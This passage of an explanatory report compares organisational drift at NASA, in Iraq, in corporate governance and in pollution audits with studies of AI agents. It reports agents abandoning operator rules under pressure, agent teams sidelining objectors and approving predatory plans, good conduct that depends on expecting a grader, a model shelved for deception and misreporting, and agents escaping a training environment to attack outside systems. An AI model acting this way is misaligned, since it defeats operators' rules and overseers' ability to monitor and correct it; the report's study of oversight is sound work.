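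The official inquiry put more of the blame on individual managers. It described a flawed decision process in which people took greater risks "because they got away with it the last time". Vaughan's explanation gained support in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia was lost after foam from its fuel tank struck its wing. NASA had come to accept falling foam in much the same way, even though the managers it held responsible for the Challenger decisions had by then moved to other posts or retired early. This suggests that the cause lay more in the organisation than in particular people. The Columbia inquiry agreed with Vaughan, but she worked on its staff, so its agreement is not fully independent.

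The early objections are harder to fit into her account. In January 1979 a NASA memorandum described Thiokol's defence of the joint as "completely unacceptable", and investigators found no reply to it. So some insiders recognised the departure while it was still new. Seven years later the burden of proof had shifted to the engineers. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they warned about the cold weather before the launch but lacked the data to persuade managers that it was unsafe to fly.

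### Local habits over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters and helicopters belonged to the same operation to protect the Kurdish population, and an American radar plane was controlling the airspace. Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisations, explained the shootdown in *Friendly Fire* (2000) as a result of practical drift, his term for the slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure.

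In Snook's account, planners write detailed rules for the worst case before an operation begins. Most days are nothing like that, and units working largely apart adjust the rules they find cumbersome to suit their own jobs. The helicopter crews, for instance, used the radio frequency and one of the identification codes meant for flights outside the protected zone even when they were inside it. They also often flew in before the fighters had made their morning sweep, although the fighters were generally supposed to go first. The controllers in the radar plane had become used to paying the helicopters little attention.

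These habits did no visible harm for about three years, because the fighters and helicopters seldom had to deal with each other. On the morning of the accident they did, and the fighter pilots were on a different frequency and got no reliable answer to their electronic queries. They flew past to look and mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones. Nobody on the radar plane stopped them. Each unit had loosened its own rules but expected the others to follow theirs.

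NASA's engineers knew about the damaged rings and formally accepted them, so a limit that no review could change might have helped. In Iraq, nobody had approved the combined result, because nobody had looked at it. A commander could have discovered the problem only by making the units practise together.

Both studies start from a disaster and work backwards, which makes it hard to tell how dangerous such departures usually are. Many organisations bend their rules for decades without an accident, and some local habits are better than the official procedure.

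### Violations that increase during a task

Researchers can run an AI agent through the same situation many times, with and without pressure, which no accident inquiry can do with an organisation. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming tasks in a row and one standing rule. In one version, the rule favoured efficiency over security and required the agent to skip a repeated security check in payment software. In the other, it required the check. The code contained comments with arguments against whichever rule the agent had, ranging from a friendly tip to warnings about legal compliance. The researchers tested three models on three such pairs of values, with ten runs of each version.

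GPT-5 mini at first obeyed the rule to skip the check, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in every run. When the rule required the check and the comments argued for speed, it hardly drifted. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also stopped following a rule against anonymising user records when comments appealed to privacy, but kept following the opposite rule under pressure. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, exported personal records without anonymising them when the comments said this would make the data more useful.

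These results show violations building up over time. The order of the tasks was random, so the later ones were not harder on average. But the agent also read more hostile comments as it worked, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the growing record of its own work. The experiment also did not test whether one violation made the next more likely, which is the central claim in Vaughan's account. Some violations occurred without any hostile comments, but a second model that checked for deliberate violations mostly found none in those cases, so they may have been lapses.

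In most of these cases the agent abandoned an instruction in favour of security or privacy, which its developers presumably wanted it to care about. The agent seems to have kept its trained values while breaking the operator's rule, so this is mostly not value drift. A human programmer told to write passwords into the code might also disobey after reading a security reviewer's warning. This is still a weakness, because anyone able to edit the code could invent a security concern to persuade the agent to break a legitimate rule.

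In their stock-market experiments, Arike and colleagues scored each agent against its own behaviour in a run without pressure. An agent that put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks in that run and 60 per cent in the test had a drift score of 0.2. All four models drifted more after a longer detour into a temporary goal, but only when the agents were also under pressure from messages, and the increase was slight for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

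When no messages pressed Claude 3.5 Haiku to drift, it bought almost entirely the right stocks after the detour, but the longer the detour had been, the more of the wrong stocks it left unsold. Someone checking only its new purchases would have found little to criticise, even though its earlier departures remained uncorrected.

The drift here grew with the amount of precedent, which resembles what happened at NASA. An important difference is that the agents had orders to make the earlier trades, so nobody had tolerated a departure. An experiment on normalisation of deviance itself would let an agent break a rule, leave the violation uncorrected in its record, and compare its next decision with that of an agent with a clean record.

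Voroshilov's simulated investment firm produced near misses of the kind NASA had learned to treat as reassuring. When the agent had the consent rule in writing and the manager asked for more recipients three times instead of six, it searched beyond the eligible clients in all 15 runs but emailed ineligible people in only two. A tester who looked only at the emails would have noticed no drift in the other 13 runs.

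### Putting the old instructions back

After Challenger, NASA promised to treat the shuttle as experimental again and to put safety ahead of the schedule. It made many of the changes the inquiry had asked for, but Vaughan reports that some were undone over the years, partly because of budget decisions by the White House and Congress. Formally restoring a standard doesn't remove the habits and pressures that weakened it.

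In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) looked for a similar effect in an AI agent that reads a description of its own character before each task and keeps notes between tasks. The original description made the agent careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive advice, let the agent build up notes from users who wanted speed, and then restored the original. A second model scored the agent's advice on five awkward decisions, such as what to do about an odd-looking payment.

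On a seven-point scale for the decisive style, the agent scored 2.0 with its original description and 7.0 with the edited one. After Tallam restored the original but kept the notes, it scored 5.4. The share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

or about two thirds. Tallam calls the experiment preliminary, since it used one family of models, a small set of tasks and a model as judge. The content of the notes is another reason for caution. One user had asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more to the team than completeness. An agent that stayed brisk may have been following that request, which nobody had withdrawn.

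A follow-up removed some of these problems. It used two models from different companies and ten tasks, and it measured numerically how far the answers differed in meaning, without a model as judge. The notes were now 50 neutral questions and answers about software. The answers differed from the original ones when the models had the edited description and the notes. After Tallam restored the original description, nearly 80 per cent of that difference remained.

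Tallam is clear that this doesn't establish memory as the cause. Answers with the edited description and no notes had moved about as far, so almost any change to the text given to the model might produce a difference of this size. No run both restored the description and cleared the notes, which would have helped to separate the explanations. The notes were also the same fixed text whichever description the agent had, so they could not have carried anything over from the edited period. The first experiment is therefore better evidence that drift can survive a correction, despite its size. Neither experiment measured whether the effect grew as notes accumulated.

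If the weights haven't changed, restoring the description and the notes together should bring back the earlier behaviour, apart from random variation. NASA, by contrast, had no way to make its engineers forget 24 successful launches. But a full reset of an AI system also erases anything useful the agent has learned.

### Teams that lose sight of the whole

Large tasks often go to an AI organisation, a team of agents with different roles and a common goal. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared such teams with single agents running the same model. They set ten tasks for a simulated consultancy and two for a software team, each with a business goal that conflicted with ethics. For the consultancy tasks, the ethics score measured how well a proposal followed principles that the researchers, most of whom work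 at Anthropic, had adapted from the company's constitution for Claude.

In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report that a single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 declined to target the most profitable borrowers because it judged this predatory lending, and instead proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team of agents proposed targeting customers in poor areas with 18-month loans that would refinance automatically, and added a plan to limit attention from regulators. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

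Dividing the work seems to explain much of the difference. A single agent saw the whole problem and regularly considered its ethics. In the teams, agents with broad roles raised concerns, while those with a narrow job, such as financial projections, just did it. These agents ignored emails from colleagues who objected, and later left those colleagues out. In Schneider's account of organisations, people who fit badly leave of their own accord, but here the other agents excluded them.

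Shen and colleagues found that simply adding review did not solve the problem, and that reviewers tended to run the existing tests and sign off. In another task, recommending news articles, one software agent planned to maximise views by promoting misinformation and asked a second agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the plan without mentioning the conflict.

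The agents somewhat resemble the units in Iraq, where everyone relied on someone else to prevent a collision. But those units started with common rules and moved away from them over several years, whereas many of the agents were never given the ethical constraint, because it dropped out when a manager agent split up the task. The obvious remedy is to repeat the constraint in every part of the work.

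The results hold up fairly well to checks. Single agents refused more often than teams, and refusals earned high ethics scores, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the gap in the consultancy tasks. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from also judged the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them 0.38 on average against 0.72 for those from single agents. The drop in ethics score from working in a team varied little with the team's size and structure but a lot with the model used.

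| Task | Loss with Claude Opus 4.1 | Loss with Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Deciding which patients to treat for sepsis | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Recommending news articles | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The gap nearly disappeared with the later model in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better alone and in a team, but the gap was as large as before. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics in both settings and showed no consistent gap. Teams therefore do not always behave worse than single agents, but testing a single agent is not enough to predict how a team will behave.

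These results compare two settings and don't measure change over time. The exclusion of objectors does suggest how a team might get worse, since each exclusion leaves fewer agents to object to the next step. To find out whether that happens, researchers would have to give the same team a series of projects, let it keep its contacts and records, and see whether its ethics scores fall.

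## Do charters and independent boards keep an organisation to its purpose, and could they keep a model to its values?

People who object to a change of course often lose the argument or leave, so some founders try to protect the organisation's purpose by law, writing it into the charter and giving particular people the power to defend it. How well this works depends mostly on who can go to court over the purpose and who can change it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried unusually elaborate versions of this, and both write the specifications that are supposed to govern their models.

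### Who can enforce a purpose, and who can change it

A charter's purpose clause states what the organisation is for. It matters most in a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duty to the purpose. A public benefit corporation has shareholders, but its directors must weigh the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and a public benefit named in the charter.

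Under foundation ownership, a nonprofit foundation holds enough of a company's voting shares to control it. An independent board consists of directors who don't work for the company or its owner, and an agreement may reserve certain decisions for them.

| Device | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause of an American nonprofit | Usually only the directors and the state attorney general | The directors, within the limits of charity law |
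| Public benefit corporation in Delaware | Shareholders with at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company | The directors together with a majority of shareholders' votes |
| Foundation ownership in Denmark | The foundation as controlling owner, under a state supervisor | The foundation's board, if the supervisor agrees |
| Independent board | Whoever the agreement or charter names | The parties to the agreement, or whoever can amend the charter |

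*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) sets out why many legal scholars doubt that the public benefit form achieves much. Courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. This protects directors who put the public first from shareholder lawsuits, but it protects those who put profit first almost as well, and the people they harm have no right to sue. Directors of ordinary companies already have most of this protection.

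The public benefit corporation form might matter more when somebody wants to buy the company. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Twitter in an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Elon Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought it was worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered whether he was the right owner and refused the offer, though they would not have had to.

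### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice-cream company in Vermont in 1978 and sold it to Unilever in 2000. In an unusual concession, the sale agreement kept an independent board in charge of the company's social mission. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), relations began to break down in 2021 over Ben & Jerry's decision to end its sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank.

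Ben & Jerry's and its independent directors later sued Unilever. They accused it of suppressing statements about Gaza and President Trump, and of removing a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. Much of the ruling concerned who was entitled to sue, and Castel found that the agreement did not allow the independent directors or the Ben & Jerry's Foundation to sue on the company's behalf. He acknowledged that the clauses giving the board authority were "in tension" with those limiting its power to sue (quoted in Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). The directors could still challenge new rules about who may sit on the board, and could sue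 in their own names over money they said Unilever owed under a 2022 settlement.

Magnum, the ice-cream business that Unilever spun off in 2025, now owns Ben & Jerry's. It introduced a code of conduct and term limits that counted years already served, and six of the eight board members left, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). They included the chair, Anuradha Mittal, though reports differ on whether Magnum ousted her in December 2025 or she stepped down in 2026.

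Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors with experience in civil rights, economic equality and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). The company also signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly and that its leaders were undermining the mission's independence (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch*). A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement and the company remained committed to its progressive values.

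Magnum, in turn, accused Mittal in a September court filing of fostering a toxic culture, appointing friends to the board over independent candidates, and steering about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyers called the filing part of a campaign to intimidate her because she speaks up for Palestinian rights.

The agreement gave the board authority over the mission but little means of defending that authority in court. Magnum also changed the rules for sitting on the board, though the court may undo that. The dispute could become a case of conversion if the new directors take up less contentious causes, because Ben & Jerry's would still have a social mission and an independent board, and the text of the 2000 agreement would be unchanged. Magnum's accusations point to the opposite risk, that a board nobody can remove may itself drift.

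### OpenAI's mission, year by year

American nonprofits describe their mission in a yearly tax filing. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, lists the wording that OpenAI used.

| Tax years | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", to share its plans openly, and to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". |
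| 2018–2019 | The promise to share plans openly disappeared. |
| 2020 | OpenAI made only small edits. |
| 2021 | The aim was now to develop and deploy safe AI, no longer to help the world build it. |
| 2022–2023 | OpenAI added that its AI should "safely" benefit humanity. |
| 2024 | One sentence remained: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". |

The last version, which OpenAI filed in late 2025, is the only one that mentions neither safety nor freedom from financial pressure. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the change and took it as a sign that profit now came before safety. OpenAI said "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". Its website still describes safety as part of the mission.

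An organisation's certificate of incorporation sets its legal purpose, and its tax filing only describes it. The purpose clause in OpenAI's original 2015 certificate covers funding AI research and technology that benefits the public, and doesn't mention safety. So when OpenAI deleted "safely" from its tax filing, it removed a promise that critics could quote but that a court probably wouldn't have enforced. Ebrahim worries that, in practice, boards are harder to hold to account for safety if the mission doesn't mention it.

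### The staff and suppliers who wanted Altman back

Unlike the Ben & Jerry's directors, OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. Many employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing. Within days Altman returned as chief executive, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

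Helen Toner, one of those directors, said the dismissal was meant to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Lawyers whom OpenAI hired to review it concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety. The dismissal is therefore a poor example of a board choosing safety over profit, but it shows what can happen when an independent board acts.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues from the episode that a company can be pushed towards profit even when its shareholders have limited power. Hart and Zingales modelled amoral drift as shareholders selling a company to a bidder who pollutes, and they proposed remedies that take power away from shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic took a similar approach, but they also gave employees and suppliers large stakes in future profits, making these groups what the paper calls "superstakeholders". AI companies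 depend heavily on a few skilled people and on computing from a few very large firms. These groups can cripple a company by withdrawing, so they can push it towards profit without having votes.

The argument explains why a board with full legal authority lost. It explains the employees' motives less well, because those who stood to gain from OpenAI's growth may also have liked Altman or thought the board had treated him badly. The same power could also protect a purpose, since staff who had joined for the mission could threaten to leave if they thought the chief executive was abandoning it. Much depends on the kind of people the company attracts, as in Schneider's account of who joins and who stays.

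### OpenAI's new structure

The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed in October 2025 to let OpenAI become a more conventional business. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26 per cent of a public benefit corporation, the OpenAI Group. Microsoft owns about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors hold the rest.

The Foundation still appoints every director of the Group, so Ebrahim's conclusion that the nonprofit gave up nearly three quarters of its control is misleading. The figure is accurate for its share of the profits. Ebrahim also lists conditions meant to protect safety. A committee of the Foundation's board can order measures that may include halting a release, and the Group's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security questions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had secured concessions that would keep charitable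 assets for their intended purpose, and predicted that OpenAI would put safety first.

Nearly the same people sit on both boards, which is the weak point. When Ebrahim wrote in early 2026, all but one of the directors served on both, and he found it hard to see how they could oversee themselves. The agreement required the Foundation to add one director of its own within a year. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. That left nine of the Foundation's eleven directors on both boards.

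*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website by critics of the company, judged that this met the minimum requirement but not its intent. It also objected to OpenAI's deals with companies in which its executives and directors hold stakes, and accused OpenAI of dismantling safety teams. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents escaped unnoticed from a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI afterwards urged California to add shutdown controls and independent audits to its safety law. The critics replied that OpenAI's own reforms were still voluntary.

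The safety committee's best-known power, the right to halt releases, would not by itself have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were still in training.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven founders will jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

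Until the filing, outsiders could not read the trust's terms, as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) complained four days earlier. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the company, the voting trustees and the holder of the founders' share can all enforce those terms. Outside shareholders can too, but only if they have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. In a company worth $1 trillion, that could mean about $100 billion of shares. A shareholder with $2 million of shares could sue over the public benefit duty, though the courts would defer to the directors.

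The list includes no public official and nobody who represents humanity, the intended beneficiary. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* pointed out this difficulty before the terms came out. Shareholders may sue trustees who harm the company, but they have little reason to sue trustees who let it do something unsafe and profitable. The trustees' right to enforce the terms helps a little, but only if one of them is willing to oppose the others.

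Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. Employees will get a special class of shares that carries votes on certain limited matters but no right to profits. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given a formal role to one of the groups that the superstakeholder argument warns about. That might be a sensible safeguard against bad trustees, but it might also let the founders and employees overrule good ones.

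The trust's known actions are mostly appointments. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as of 7 October 2026. The trust was entitled to elect four of the seven directors, but one of its seats had been empty since May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie. Although the trust had the right to elect a majority, management would normally have won a vote that split along those lines while the seat was empty.

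Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its formal role in safety decisions is narrow. Sharma explains that under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether an assessment of a model's risks is adequate. The trust and the board must both approve the assessment only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems create much of the risk anyway. This gives the trust a real veto over an argument that competition makes tempting, but there is no public case of the trust using it against management's wishes.

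In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares Anthropic and OpenAI with Google, an ordinary for-profit company. She finds that all three ultimately put money ahead of mission when the two conflict, whatever their legal structure. If so, the structures have made little difference. But the sample is only three companies, all under the same pressure to raise money in an extremely expensive industry, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without its trust.

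### Foundation-owned firms in Denmark

Evidence from a much larger group of companies is more encouraging. Foundations control many Danish businesses, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn compared foundation-owned companies with others. The foundations rarely gave up ownership, and their companies borrowed less, changed managers less often and survived longer.

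In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies did better when there was some distance between the foundation's board and the company's managers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, which reviews this research, interprets this distance as keeping the foundation from simply adopting the managers' view. The companies also seem to do well when the foundation's directors feel and act like owners.

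OpenAI's overlapping boards provide little of that distance. Anthropic's trust provides more, but its trustees serve one-year terms, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* doubts that they will come to think like owners in such a short time. In Denmark, a public authority also supervises these foundations and must approve changes to their charters. The attorneys general have a comparable role over OpenAI's Foundation, but Anthropic's trust has no such supervisor.

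These results show that a foundation with no owners of its own can last for generations and run a business competently. They are weaker evidence that it would sacrifice profit for its purpose. Danish foundations commonly exist to keep a company going and to give part of its profits to good causes, so a profitable brewery serves the purpose. OpenAI's or Anthropic's purpose could one day require the company to give up a profitable product. Founders may also be more likely to leave an already stable company to a foundation, which would explain part of the difference in survival.

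The United States has a few similar arrangements, and Ebrahim thinks they would have suited OpenAI better. When Health Net, a nonprofit health insurer in California, became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80 per cent of its equity to a separate health foundation. A nonprofit institute owns the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, which is a public benefit corporation. In both cases the nonprofit had most or all of the shares, which would also have given it most of the profits.

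### When the charter is also the training material

A specification, like a charter, states what its subject is for. But the Ben & Jerry's directors could ask a judge to enforce their agreement, whereas only the developer can enforce a specification, by retraining, restricting or withdrawing the model. The developer can also amend the text whenever it likes, as OpenAI did with its Model Spec. Users who rely on the document can complain or leave.

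The bigger difference is that a specification is also training material, so the same text both produces the model's behaviour and is the standard for judging it. The model needs little enforcement if the training works, but if the training fails, someone has to notice, and a check based on the same reading of the text may miss the failure.

Suppose developers read a rule on honesty as forbidding only false statements, overlooking misleading omissions. They write the training examples and the grader's instructions on that basis. In 1,000 answers, the model makes 10 false statements and misleads by omission in another 50. The grader reports a failure rate of 1 per cent when the true rate is 6 per cent. Further training against this grader could remove the false statements and bring the reported rate to zero while leaving all 50 omissions. A second team that read the specification afresh and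 wrote its own tests might find them.

Training on a text can also teach a model what is likely to be enforced. The late o3 checkpoint became more honest once it believed that its grader rewarded honesty, and a specification could similarly show a reward-seeking model what its developers are likely to check. Developers can look for good conduct that depends on expecting a check by keeping some tests out of the training material.

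Training on a text has one advantage over any charter because it may change what a model gives weight to, whereas no court can make a manager care about the poor. Whether it instils the intended values depends on the training methods, and company law is no guide to those.

### An overseer that can stop an update

The closest counterpart to an independent board would be a separate overseer, either a person or a program, that can stop an update. The overseer would compare each new version of a model with a stored earlier version before release, and could refuse the release if the model's values seemed to have shifted. For a system that learns through memory, the overseer could approve or reject changes to its stored notes.

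The company cases suggest two questions about such an overseer. The first is who can replace it, since the owner of Ben & Jerry's changed the rules for sitting on the board. The second is whether every update needs its approval, since Anthropic's trust must approve risk assessments in only one situation. Sharma proposes three further tests for companies that also apply here. Somebody must have clear authority to pause a release, the company must have enough money to survive the delay, and bypassing the rules must have consequences. He suggests that finance chiefs work out beforehand what a 90-day delay would cost.

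An AI developer can enforce oversight in a way that company law can't. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's could only go to court after the event, but a developer could build its release software so that an update won't run without the overseer's cryptographic key. Going ahead without approval would then take deliberate effort. The model also can't threaten to resign, as Altman's colleagues did. But staff who want the update can, and customers and investors can threaten to leave. The developer's managers might also order a second release system that doesn't need the key. The overseer's power therefore still depends on the company's own governance.

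If a system learns continuously, people could not review every change, and other programs would do much of the oversight. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a working example, a team of AI agents that writes documents. The Composer drafts the text. The Corroborator checks the draft against the sources and sends it back if it finds unsupported claims. The Critic then judges how well the draft is argued, without seeing the sources.

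Waites mainly argues that software should enforce the division of roles. A bank may tell its advisers not to talk to its traders, but they still can. The Critic has no function for opening the source documents, so it cannot read them even if it is told to or tries to.

Waites reports that the system completed 69 per cent of 474 writing projects, after an average of 4.3 rounds of revision. The Corroborator classed 52 per cent of the drafts it checked as containing fabrication. One project was impossible without making things up. The Composer tried to do so at first, but over five rounds of criticism it moved towards refusing the task and suggesting alternatives, although nobody had told it to refuse.

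Waites presents these as observations, not a controlled experiment, so they can't show that one careful agent would have done worse. He also reports that quality scores rose by 79 per cent between first and accepted drafts. But the system accepts a draft only when its score passes a threshold, so much of that rise follows from the design. All the agents came from one family of models, so they may share blind spots. The system drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's direction.

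Even so, the reviewers did better here than in the experiments of Shen and colleagues, where reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. This is possibly because Waites's Corroborator has a separate job, the evidence it needs and the power to block a draft. Its standard is also easier to apply, because it can check a claim against a source, while a program that checks a model's values has only a specification, whose words need interpreting.

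In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) would extend this kind of structure to populations of agents. They argue that training can't guarantee good behaviour, because a model may learn a different goal from the intended one, may set its safety rules aside when they get in the way, or may collude with other agents even though each behaves well alone. Their remedy is a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalised, and how the system records and reviews evidence. Monitors apply rewards and penalties while the agents work, so that following the rules becomes each agent's best option.

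This approach gives up on securing the values themselves and governs conduct instead. That may be prudent for agents that can't be trusted, and it doesn't require anyone to read a model's aims from its weights. But it has the weakness Kerr found in pay. The designers have to penalise the right things, and an agent that complies only to avoid penalties has no reason to comply where the monitors can't detect a violation. Pierucci and colleagues expect capable agents to deceive their overseers, so this is a serious difficulty for their own proposal. The people who write the graph are also in the same position as the owners of Ben & Jerry's, since they can change the rules meant to hold the system to its purpose.

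## Do outside audits catch drift in time?

An outside auditor doesn't need a seat on the board, so managers can't weaken the audit by changing who sits there. But the company usually chooses the auditor and pays the bill, and an auditor who reports too many problems may not get the job again. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with factories in western India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

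In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial Indian state, introduced yearly audits for the state's more polluting plants. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. A firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its licence for a false report.

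But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

The researchers checked the reports by sending engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that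 a plant was within the limit.

The auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the engineers found. This suggests that many auditors were writing down a number that would cause no trouble, rather than adjusting a true reading downwards.

### A different way of hiring auditors

Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half to use it in 2009 and 2010, while the rest continued as before.

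| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at whatever price it could negotiate | A central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who rechecked the work | Hardly anyone | Engineers, who repeated a random 20 per cent of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

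Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants they were assigned than at plants that hired them. The improvement therefore came from auditors responding to what the system rewarded, as the insurance staff did in Kerr's essay, rather than from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

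Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (the standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

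Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator used its powers. When its own inspectors found a plant at less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent. Accurate audits therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up, but gave the others very little. An audit can correct drift only if somebody acts on the result. NASA kept flying the shuttle even after its engineers accurately reported damaged O-rings.

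### Who chooses, who pays and who rechecks

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They doubt that any single change would have worked. Without rechecks, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and still invented the readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have brought auditors business. And if fees had stayed below the cost of proper measurements, even a randomly assigned auditor couldn't have afforded to take them.

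Two comparisons that were not randomised give weaker evidence about the separate parts of the new system. Reported pollution at the plants under that system fell throughout the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy payments began in the second. When the engineers had recently rechecked an auditor's work at a plant under the old system, the auditor also seemed to report more accurately at other such plants.

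In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when one of them had audited the factory before, and when the team had less training. Nobody assigned the auditors at random or knew the true number of violations, so the factories that paid may have been better run. Still, the finding about payment is consistent with the Gujarat experiment, though it comes from a different industry and many countries.

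The result about repeat visits supports changing auditors regularly. Rotation isn't enough by itself, since Gujarat already limited audit firms to three years at the same plant and still got false reports.

### OpenAI fails its own model

AI developers test their models before release, and in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a release because of such tests. According to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had improved on faults such as laziness but fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on reporting its work to them. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had also been more deceptive in the tests than its predecessor and didn't always disclose its actions accurately.

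If the Journal is right, this is close to value drift between successive versions. The new model gave less weight to honesty than the old one. OpenAI presumably didn't intend this, but it noticed the change before users received the model.

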